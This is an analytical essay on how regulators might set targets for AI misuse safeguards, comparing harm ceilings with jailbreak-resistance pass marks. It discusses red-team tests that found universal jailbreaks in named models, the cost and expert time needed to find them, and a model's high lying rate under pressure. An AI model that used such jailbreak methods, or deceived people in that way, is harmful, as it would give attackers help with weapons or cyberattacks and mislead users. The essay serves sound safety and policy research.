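# Residual-harm targets and safeguard-performance targets in the regulation of AI misuse

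## What the two kinds of target require

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm. The main concern is general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chat assistants, because anyone with an account can ask them to write code or explain science. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the production of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Removing a dangerous ability altogether is often unattractive because the same ability has good uses. A model that helps scientists to develop medicines might also help terrorists to develop toxins, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024).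 Developers can instead leave the ability in the model and add safeguards against misuse, and a regulator then has to decide how good those safeguards must be.

There are two main ways to write that requirement. A residual-harm target requires the harm still expected from misuse, once the defences are in place, to stay below a stated tolerable level. For example, it might limit a model to one additional expected death a year, where expected deaths are the probability of an attack multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A safeguard-performance target requires the defences to reach a stated score in a defined test. For example, it might oblige the developer to block 99% of the attacks in a standard test.

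### The basic terms

A safeguard is any measure that stops or discourages misuse of a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set: training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), identity checks, account bans, reports to the police, cash rewards for people who disclose vulnerabilities, and quick repair of those vulnerabilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, groups such measures by function in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful help, access safeguards deny access to dangerous people, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time.

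A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests rather than for a single one. Clymer and colleagues define it as an automatic or trivially easy way to rewrite any question so that the model answers as it would with no restrictions. An attacker who has one therefore has something close to the model before safeguards, which Clymer and colleagues define as a version trained to be helpful and to answer every request. The model after safeguards is the version the public gets.

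Uplift is the gain in an attacker's speed, reach or chance of success from using the model rather than other available means. Those other means, which may include search engines, textbooks and rival models, form the baseline against which an analyst measures the gain. A bottleneck is an obstacle outside the model, such as scarce materials, manual skill or detection by the police. Good advice on one step adds little if the attacker is stuck on another. NIST stresses that public harm often requires a chain of tasks, that a model helps with only some of them, and that controls on physical materials may affect the real level of risk much more than the model does.

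### Two models, opposite verdicts

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse each of two AI models, A and B. Each person makes one attempt and gives up after a refusal, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. Model A's safeguards block 99.9% of attacks, but the model has a dangerous ability that is not available anywhere else. Model B's safeguards block only 90%, but the help they are meant to block is freely available elsewhere.

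| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of attacks blocked | 99.9% | 90% |
| Attackers who get help | 1 | 100 |
| Added chance of success for each of them | 1 in 100 | none |
| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Additional expected deaths per year | 10 | 0 |

If safeguards must block at least 99% of attacks, Model A passes and Model B fails. The results reverse if a model may add no more than one expected death a year, a limit Model A exceeds by a factor of ten. The block rate does not depend on what the safeguards protect. Expected harm is the product of several quantities, so a model whose safeguards fail only once in a thousand attacks can still exceed the harm limit if each failure is severe enough.

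Model A would pass both rules if bottlenecks held attackers back so firmly that its help raised their chances by only 1 in 10,000, because the toll would then drop to 0.1 expected deaths a year. There is also a case for failing Model B. "Freely available" is a judgement about the rest of the world that may be wrong or go out of date, whereas 90% is a test result. The developer's next model might also have a new and dangerous ability behind the same weak safeguards. Still, on the facts as given, the 99% rule would make the developer spend money on withholding what anyone can already find, and it would clear the more dangerous model for release.

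### Which harm counts

Model B passes the harm rule only because the rule counts additional deaths. Total risk is all the harm expected with the model deployed, and marginal risk is that total minus the harm expected without the model. Suppose the free help gives each of the 1,000 attackers a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The expected toll is then 100 deaths a year with or without Model B on the market, so its marginal risk is zero. A ceiling of one death on total risk would fail Model B, and every other model, for harm that withdrawing the model would not prevent.

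For similar reasons, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer thresholds on marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. They add that the increase should be an absolute number, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Marginal thresholds also have a practical argument in their favor. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that catastrophes are rare and the evidence on them is thin, so analysts can often meaningfully compare two situations even when they cannot put a trustworthy probability on either.

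The weak point of marginal risk is that it depends on the choice of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, a world with roughly the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It finds that AI developers are inconsistent about which one they use. The choice could determine whether Model B has any marginal risk. If the free help comes from old textbooks, Model B's marginal risk is zero on either baseline. If the help comes from a rival company's poorly protected model, the marginal risk is still zero on the post-AI baseline but might be large on the pre-AI one.

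Company policies often compare a model's risk with that of competitors' models. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, and at least six of them referred to this relative risk, explicitly or implicitly. The reasoning is that one company's restraint achieves little because attackers would use the worse-protected model instead. This holds only if attackers know about the rival model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues find the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely.

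Regulators also have to choose whether to count harm per model or across all models. If ten developers each release a model that adds 0.9 expected deaths a year, every model meets a limit of one, but together they add nine. Harm can also build up over time if each developer compares its new release with what is already on the market and finds only a small increase. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Safeguard scores have a similar problem. If ten models each let 1% of attacks through and their failures are independent, an attacker who tries all ten has nearly a one in ten chance of getting help.

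The literature is split on whether a residual-harm target should apply to a single AI system or to AI systems as a whole. Clymer and colleagues construct a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for a single AI assistant, whose expected large-scale harm must stay below a threshold. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, define risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. Somebody would then have to divide that aggregate among developers, some of whom may not exist yet. Koessler and colleagues propose that a threshold should be stricter the fewer risk scenarios it covers, because it then covers a smaller fraction of the total risk. The same reasoning would make a limit for one model much stricter than a limit for the industry.

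### Capability thresholds and process duties

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers of the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds to decide which risks are acceptable. A capability threshold is a level of ability, measured before safeguards, at which the developer has to take further measures. It is neither a residual-harm target nor a safeguard-performance target. Koessler and colleagues see an advantage in such thresholds, because evaluators can measure what a model can do much more reliably than how much harm will follow. They also call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, because risk depends on how many malicious people there are, what means they have, and how well society has prepared.

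The wording of a threshold can bring it closer to a harm test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The "High" level in OpenAI's April 2025 framework depends on what the model can do, such as automating a complete cyber operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold depends on whether the model gives enough uplift to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model can reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Meta's February 2025 framework came even closer to a harm test. Williams and colleagues report that a model reached the framework's "critical" threshold only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. Model A might well meet that test, but Model B could not.

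Even so, a threshold of this type determines when the developer should add safeguards, while a residual-harm target would apply to whatever harm remains afterward.

Process duties require a developer to test a model, document the results and report them. NIST's draft is a voluntary example. It sets out seven objectives, from identifying misuse risks to disclosing how the developer manages them, and suggests records to keep for each practice. It also recommends safeguards in proportion to the risk, so it is not purely procedural, but it sets no pass mark and no ceiling on harm. A developer whose careful tests showed that Model A adds ten expected deaths a year would fulfill a pure process duty by recording and publishing that finding. The case for such duties is that they produce the evidence either target would depend on.

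In practice, rules mix all of these. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. The terms, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), allow a company to base a threshold on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or other risk factors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the resulting frameworks differ in how they define risk tiers, how often they call for evaluations, and how much mitigation they promise.

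OpenAI's April 2025 framework combines capability thresholds, safeguard requirements and a harm test. Models that reach a capability threshold require safeguards. If a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, subject to several conditions. One of these is the harm test, which requires that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".

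The safeguard part of such frameworks can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer's promise that its model will "robustly" resist manipulation and harmful requests, because much of the value of such a threshold lies in knowing in advance what counts as robust. Such a promise needs a test and a number before it is a safeguard-performance target.

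### How many failures to allow

The choice between the two targets matters mainly because safeguards are imperfect. A model that never helped an attacker would have a full score and add no harm through misuse. NIST describes safeguards as often brittle, because models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply if the user rephrases the request or adds text to it. The UK AI Security Institute warns that safeguards sufficient at release may become inadequate as people develop new jailbreaks. One of its sample requirements is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. Read literally, that allows no failures, and it is hard to see how any developer could prove compliance.

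A usable pass mark therefore has to be below 100%, and the test alone cannot determine the number. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* asks which thresholds on a measure of safeguards fit a given level of risk. The invented figures for Model A show how to calculate one. Without safeguards, all 1,000 attackers would get the model's help and each would gain a 1 in 100 chance of killing 1,000 people, so the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year. To reduce that to one death a year, the safeguards can let through only one attack in 10,000, so the pass mark has to be 99.99%. For a model that would add only ten expected deaths a year without safeguards, a pass mark of 90% is enough to meet the same target.

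Campos and colleagues state that fixing any two of risk tolerance, capability level and required safeguard score determines the third. They doubt that this gives developers much freedom at present. Few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so the safeguard score is often more or less fixed, and developers can really vary only how capable a model they build or release.

Uncertainty in the harm estimate makes the pass mark uncertain too. If experts cannot tell whether Model A's help raises an attacker's chances by 1 in 100 or by 1 in 10,000, the right pass mark could be anywhere from 99.99% to 99%, or from one tolerated failure in 10,000 to a hundred. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates are too unreliable to settle decisions by themselves. They would have companies use the estimates to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the thresholds. A regulator could treat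 safeguard scores the same way, using a rough estimate of harm to choose the required score and then enforcing that score. Choosing a score without an estimate would still involve a judgement about harm. Campos and colleagues observe that developers that state no risk tolerance still set one implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and that most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

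## How a safeguard-performance target is measured

To enforce a required score, a regulator also has to specify the test that produces it. The test has five parts: a set of forbidden requests, a model with particular safeguards switched on, attackers with a budget, a way of grading the answers, and a pass mark. Changing any one of them can change the score substantially, even if the model stays the same.

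In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe a test in enough detail to follow all five parts. In June and July 2026, their team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, searched for universal jailbreaks in the flagship models of four companies. The current models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

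### The forbidden requests

Timm and colleagues assembled 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half are technical questions whose answers have little or no legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half make the harmful aim obvious. A test with only obvious requests would probably overstate how well a model handles attackers who don't reveal their purpose.

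Badly chosen requests can also make a model look less safe than it is. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined 160 prompts classed as harmful in a large jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering would clearly have breached OpenAI's policy for only one of ten prompts about political activities. The models in that study answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts without any jailbreak, and some of the answers that looked like failures were ordinary help.

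The choice of domain matters at least as much. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute's testers needed five hours to unlock biological misuse and ten minutes to unlock other harmful content. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, may cover only one category of misuse, and that categories with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend. An average over several domains can hide such differences. Timm and colleagues found that an expert's prompts exposed ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 but none for its successor, Grok 4.5. The numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

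### The safeguards switched on

A company may offer one model through a chat app, a programming interface and private contracts, with different safeguards on each. Letting customers retrain the model, or leaving out some of the filters, may create weaknesses that a test of the chat app would miss. The extreme case is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its users can disable the monitoring and easily remove the trained refusals. Davies estimates that such models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

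Test settings also affect the results. Timm and colleagues sent their prompts through the companies' programming interfaces and ran most models at a high reasoning level, because models that reason for longer are generally harder to jailbreak. Their results therefore describe the models near their most robust. They scored only the models' text responses, so an account ban or police report that followed an answer would not change the score.

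### The attackers and their budget

Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who tests systems by attacking them) put together another 500. The models, requests and grader were the same for both sets. Of the random prompts, 63 (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 (1.8%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's prompts, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

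The test left out adaptive attacks, in which a person or program keeps revising a prompt in response to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these can be especially effective against the most robust models, but they cost much more to run. The UK institute does use them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes its red team sending thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed model until it complied. The same team recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, in hacking or any other area. The two teams may have tested different models, and the UK team may not have found a universal jailbreak in those six hours. Still, a fixed list of prompts is a much weaker test than six hours of attacks by a specialist team.

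A budget also includes the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported an 89% success rate for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each request and needed only one success, while the older method was scored on a single final answer. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues put the unaltered requests from Chu and colleagues' study to Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, 50 times each at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% with one try per request, but they used a different grader.

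### Grading the answers

Large tests usually leave the grading to another AI model, which makes mistakes of its own. Chouldechova and colleagues give the effect as a formula. If α is the true success rate of the attacks, the expected score is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader catches and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems each give in to exactly half of the attacks, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates still come out at 60% and 46%, because the grader's mistakes lean in different directions on the two systems.

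Timm and colleagues checked their grader against human judgements of 600 answers. It agreed with people 89% of the time, wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely above the 75% needed to count as universal. In biology the grader missed 33%, so the same jailbreak would score 67% and not be counted. The miss rate must vary, since they did find universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, but the published counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low.

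The people who checked the grader were not specialists in weapons or hacking. They looked for answers specific enough for a specialist to judge, so a detailed but wrong answer could still count as a success.

### The pass mark and the main scores

The 75% threshold applies to each attack separately. A jailbreak that gets answers to 70% of the requests in a domain is not counted, so a model with a hundred such jailbreaks would have the same count as a model that refused every request. For the model as a whole, Timm and colleagues propose a "minimal standard" that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the types they tested should reliably produce usable harmful help. They say that failing this standard shows that a model's safeguards are behind the state of the art, but passing it does not show that the model is secure.

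The simplest of the other measures is the answer rate, the share of forbidden requests that the model answers. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, cites xAI's claim that Grok 4's answer rate on "harmful queries" is 0% or 1%.

| Score | What it measures | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | Share of forbidden requests answered | 0% or 1% for Grok 4 | xAI, as cited in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* |
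| Attack success rate | Share of forbidden requests that an attack gets answered | Over 75% in at least one domain for each of 63 random prompts against Grok 4.5 | Timm and colleagues |
| Cost of a universal jailbreak | Average spending to find one by random search | $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Timm and colleagues |
| Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Working time of a skilled red-teamer | 10 minutes for one system, over 7 hours for another released six months later | AI Security Institute |

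Expert time is the closest measure of evasion cost, the time or money an attacker must spend to get past safeguards. But it measures the effort of the person who breaks the safeguards, and someone who copies a published jailbreak needs far less time or money. The ten-minute result in the table came from a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour result required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. It has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so the useful measure for its testers has been how long a system takes to break.

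A bounty programme pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. Its results are hard to turn into a score, because a lack of reports could mean that the safeguards are strong or that the prize is small. Public competitions make comparison easier, since many people attack several models under the same rules. Using data from one such competition, the institute found almost no relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack (an R² of 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). It attributes robustness mostly to the effort companies put into their defences.

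A model that refused everything would get perfect scores on all of these measures, so a test also needs a false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards block. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions, of which 100 are malicious. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% would block about 10,000 legitimate questions to stop at most 100 malicious ones. The false-positive rate is separate from the 2.3% above, which describes the grader's mistakes.

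### xAI's one-in-twenty rule

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, is a rare example of a developer that published a numerical safeguard-performance target for misuse and later removed it. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, the thresholds were still placeholders such as "X%", with the real numbers to follow in a later version. The version of 20 August had a number. xAI (2025) would accept a system for deployment on condition of "maintaining an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries".

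The queries came from an internal set on biology and chemistry that xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The set also contained benign queries, but xAI did not limit how many of those a model could refuse. For cyberattacks, the company relied on its basic policy of refusing clearly criminal requests and set no numerical target.

xAI made public only one of the five parts of its test, the pass mark. The AI Lab Watch post criticizes xAI for not specifying whether the 1 in 20 limit applied with or without jailbreaks. In the test by Timm and colleagues, almost every chemistry request failed on every model without a jailbreak, whereas a universal jailbreak gets more than 75% of a domain's requests answered. A model could therefore comfortably meet the 5% limit on plain requests and exceed it fifteenfold when jailbroken.

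xAI claimed that Grok 4's rate of 0% or 1% held even against jailbreaks. According to the post, though, the model still answered a direct request for instructions to make a nerve agent the week after xAI made that claim, and began to refuse only later. The post's author suspected that xAI's test set was unrealistic, perhaps containing only queries that stated a wish to do harm. One blogger's spot check is thin evidence about an average, but the rule gave outsiders no way to run a better one. The post also objects to any fixed list of queries. If a user can easily find one universal jailbreak, it makes no difference that the model resists most other attacks, because the user can repeat the one that works.

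The August document's second limit required a model's rate of lying to be below 50% in a test that pressures it to lie. About a week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9%. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* confirmed the breach from company documents. xAI did not state whether the model met the 1-in-20 limit. It justified the release by pointing out that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Both reasons concern expected harm, which the company's rule did not allow for.

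In December 2025, xAI (2025) repeated the 1-in-20 criterion word for word in a renamed framework. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 contains neither that figure nor the dishonesty limit. Instead, xAI (2026) promises to release a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable, given the scale and probability of harm and the strength of the safeguards. To decide this, xAI reviews "risk tiers" for each category of risk and adds safety margins, but the framework does not specify either. The new version mentions testing against public and non-public jailbreaks, at least for cyber misuse. Its release test also covers harm, which an answer rate does not measure. But a residual-harm target needs a stated tolerable level of harm, and the new framework does not give one to replace the 1-in-20 figure, which was hard to interpret.

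### What repeated tries do to a 5% rate

Suppose the 1 in 20 did include jailbreaks, and that each try at a forbidden request had an independent 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in n tries would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% after 20 tries and 90% after 45. An attacker who kept trying for an afternoon would probably get an answer from a model that met xAI's limit.

Real tries are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Imagine 100 forbidden requests with an average success rate of 5%. If every request has a 5% chance on each try, an attacker who tries each one 20 times will get answers to about 64 of them. If five requests always succeed and the other 95 never do, the attacker will get five answers, however many times they try. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this in Llama 2. Over most of the range, making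 the model's answers more random hardly changed the average single-try success rate of about 20%. But it gave more requests a small chance of success, so the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries went up.

Attackers also learn which prompts work. With 63 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 random prompts, someone drawing prompts at random against Grok 4.5 has a 90% chance of finding one within 36 draws. Using that prompt, they succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one domain, and they can share it with others. Account bans reduce attackers' chances, because repeated failures may get them banned before they find a prompt that works. The repeated-tries formula is best used as a warning that small success rates can add up over many tries, but it cannot forecast how many attackers will succeed.

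### What zero failures shows

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in 1,500 prompts. Statisticians use a rule of thumb called the rule of three for such results. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np) for small p. This chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

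The rule requires a random sample, so only the 1,000 random prompts qualify, and they put the rate below about 0.3%. Timm and colleagues estimate that their techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. At a rate of 0.3%, 300,000 of these would be working jailbreaks, not counting the ones the grader missed. Verifying a high pass mark this way also takes many trials. Confirming the 99.99% that Model A needed in the earlier example would take about 30,000 trials with no failures.

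The larger problem is that attackers do not choose prompts at random. The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for prompts drawn the way the tester drew them. On Grok 4.5, the rate rose from 6.3% to 77% when the expert chose the prompts. A weakness that affects one prompt in ten million would almost certainly go undetected in any random test a regulator could afford. An adaptive search might still find it, because each reply can show attackers whether they are getting closer, and once they find it they can use it every time. A clean result is therefore more informative when the testers searched hard, and they should report their hours, methods and skills alongside any finding of "no failures".

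### What no score contains

Even a perfect measurement of robustness would cover only requests and answers, not who is attacking. A state intelligence service can easily afford seven hours of expert work, but an angry teenager may not be able to. The score is also the same whether ten people or ten thousand are attacking.

The measurement also does not show how much an answer helps the person who receives it, so Model B could fail a 99% rule without adding any harm. The AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance with a request may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

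The score also doesn't account for bottlenecks that may stop an attacker who has a correct and complete answer. To estimate expected harm from expert hours, the UK AI Security Institute proposes feeding the test results into a separate model, along with evidence on the AI's capabilities and how attackers behave.

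## How a residual-harm target is calculated

To check whether residual harm is within a limit, someone has to convert the results of a safeguard test into expected deaths or dollars of damage a year. Clymer and colleagues published a harm model for this in May 2025, as part of their safety case for a hypothetical developer's AI assistant. The model is based on the idea that safeguards slow attackers down. A test measures the added time, and the model estimates how many attackers would give up rather than spend it.

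### What goes into the estimate

The harm model covers one route to harm and one type of attacker, a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. The developer needs seven inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Threat experts |
| D | Damage per successful attempt | Threat experts |
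| f(t) | How much time different attackers are willing to invest | Threat experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after investing time t, without the assistant | Threat experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Threat experts, using tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Q | Harmful requests an attacker makes per day if nothing blocks them | Threat experts, using tests of dangerous capabilities |
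| E(r) | Total time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards | Safeguard test |

Six of the seven depend on expert judgement. Experts estimating the situation without AI may be able to draw on past events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes building such estimates from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, then having a specialist in the field review each scenario.

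The last input, E(r), is an evasion cost that covers more than the hours an expert needs to find a first jailbreak. Each member of a red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each tester has obtained over time. Each answer gets a grade from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from an assistant without safeguards). This produces one curve per tester, and the developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

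Clymer and colleagues want testers who are at least as capable and well equipped as the novices they stand in for. Contractors should earn a bonus for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the developer, because a shareholder might want the safeguards to hold.

Account bans have to be handled separately because a tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer therefore lets testers keep their accounts, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty so that the estimate still accounts for bans. A second red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks.

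### The equations

Expected harm per year without the assistant is

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

and expected harm with the safeguarded assistant is

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Each integral is a weighted average. It takes the chance of success after each possible investment of time, weights it by the share of attackers who would invest that much, and adds up the results. This gives the fraction of attempts that succeed. Multiplying by the number of attempts and the damage per success turns that fraction into harm per year. The assistant's marginal risk, which Clymer and colleagues call its uplift, is the difference:

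U = R_post − R_none

Nobody measures p_post, the success curve with safeguards, directly. Clymer and colleagues derive it by delaying the curve for the unprotected assistant:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose an attack plan needs 100 answers and an attacker can use five a day without safeguards, so the work takes 20 days. If getting those answers past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. The answers are as good as before, but fewer attackers will persist for 60 days.

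The paper's equation for R_none has p_pre in place of p_none. This must be a mistake, because the paper defines p_none as the curve for a world without the assistant. The printed equation would include the assistant's help in the baseline.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Four novices a year each attempt an attack that would kill 500 people, so the toll would be 2,000 deaths a year if every attempt succeeded. Without the assistant, 0.5% of attempts succeed. With an unprotected assistant, the task takes 20 days, half the attackers are willing to work that long, and 8% of those succeed. To keep the arithmetic simple, nobody succeeds before finishing the task.

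| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist | Successful attempts | Expected deaths per year | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | n/a | n/a | 0.5% | 10 | n/a |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 50% | 4% | 80 | 70 |
| Safeguards add 40 days | 60 | 10% | 0.8% | 16 | 6 |
| New jailbreak cuts the delay to 10 days | 30 | 40% | 3.2% | 64 | 54 |

With a ceiling of 10 additional deaths a year, the developer could release the assistant with the original safeguards. After the new jailbreak, the same assistant causes more than five times as many additional deaths as the ceiling allows, although its abilities, the number of attackers and the damage per attack have not changed. The slip in the printed equation would raise the baseline from 10 deaths to 80 and make the safeguarded assistant appear to save 64 lives a year.

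The harm model treats E(r) as a spread of values rather than a single average because expected harm can change while the average stays the same. Suppose the average delay in the example is still 40 days, but half of the attackers know a trick that cuts it to 10 days and the other half face 70. Of the attackers with the trick, 40% persist, and of the others, between 0% and 10% do. Overall, 20% to 25% persist, so the expected toll is between 32 and 40 deaths instead of 16. The marginal risk is then at least 22, more than twice the ceiling.

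### Keeping the estimate current

Because new jailbreaks can appear after release, Clymer and colleagues add three operating rules to their harm model. The developer tests the assistant before release and deploys it only if the estimated risk is below the ceiling. It keeps testing while the assistant is in use, and the red team may spend months looking for jailbreaks, following social media and buying them on black markets, as attackers might. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the ceiling, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

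The month is an arbitrary placeholder for however long a developer would need. Whether it is short enough depends on how fast attackers can exploit a failure, which Clymer and colleagues estimate with a simulation. Simulated attackers begin at random times. At a chosen moment a universal jailbreak appears, and the assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards. Attackers who are partway through an attempt keep their progress. For example, someone who has worked for 45 days might have the same chance of success as an unhindered attacker after 15 days. After the jailbreak appears, that person's chance rises as an unhindered attacker's would from day 15 onward.

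Averaged over many runs, risk climbs gradually, because even unhindered attackers need time to finish. With the settings Clymer and colleagues chose, risk crossed the ceiling after three months. A developer that needs one month to respond would then have two months to notice the problem. If criminals keep a jailbreak to themselves, much of that time could pass before the developer identifies the rising risk and starts to respond.

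The three-month lag depends on the simulation's settings and would differ for another attack. In the invented example, someone who starts on the day the new jailbreak appears could finish 30 days later, just as the developer's month ends, and attackers already partway through could finish sooner. The simulation also assumes that the rate of new attempts stays constant after the jailbreak appears. This is implausible for a well-publicized jailbreak, which might encourage more people to try.

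The ceiling could limit either the total expected deaths in a year or the rate at any moment, and the two readings can treat a temporary rise in risk differently. Suppose marginal risk jumps at once from a rate of 6 deaths a year to a rate of 54, and the developer brings it back down after a month. Eleven months at the lower rate and one at the higher rate add up to 10 expected deaths for the year. A second such month would bring the total to 14. A ceiling of 10 on the yearly total would just permit the first lapse but not the second, while a ceiling of 10 a year on the rate at any moment would forbid both. Clymer and colleagues use the stricter reading, in which the developer acts before the estimated rate crosses the ceiling.

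### Testing the six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their equations. They concede that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk.

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and attempts are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
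4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers send the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and just spend longer on them.
6. Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed is probably the most doubtful. The harm model includes people who give up partway, but not people who try only because an assistant has made the attack look feasible. If the assistant in the invented example drew in four more attackers like the first four, the toll with safeguards would double to 32 deaths. The toll without the assistant would still be 10, so marginal risk would rise from 6 to 22. Analysts could easily fix this by using separate values of *a* with and without the assistant, if they had evidence for those values.

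Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made a more flexible calculation, using harm models for nine types of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. In each model, AI can change four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given success in the one before. No single factor was the main source of added harm across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source, partly because more attempts bring a greater risk of arrest.

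These results are weak evidence about real attackers. Nine human experts made estimates for only one scenario, and for the full set Murray and colleagues used a language model to play various experts. But the results show that people who build harm models for cyberattacks see several ways for AI to add harm, and that a calculation based only on time would miss some of them. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, so their totals describe harm before safeguards. Estimating residual harm would also require a measure of how hard the safeguards are to evade.

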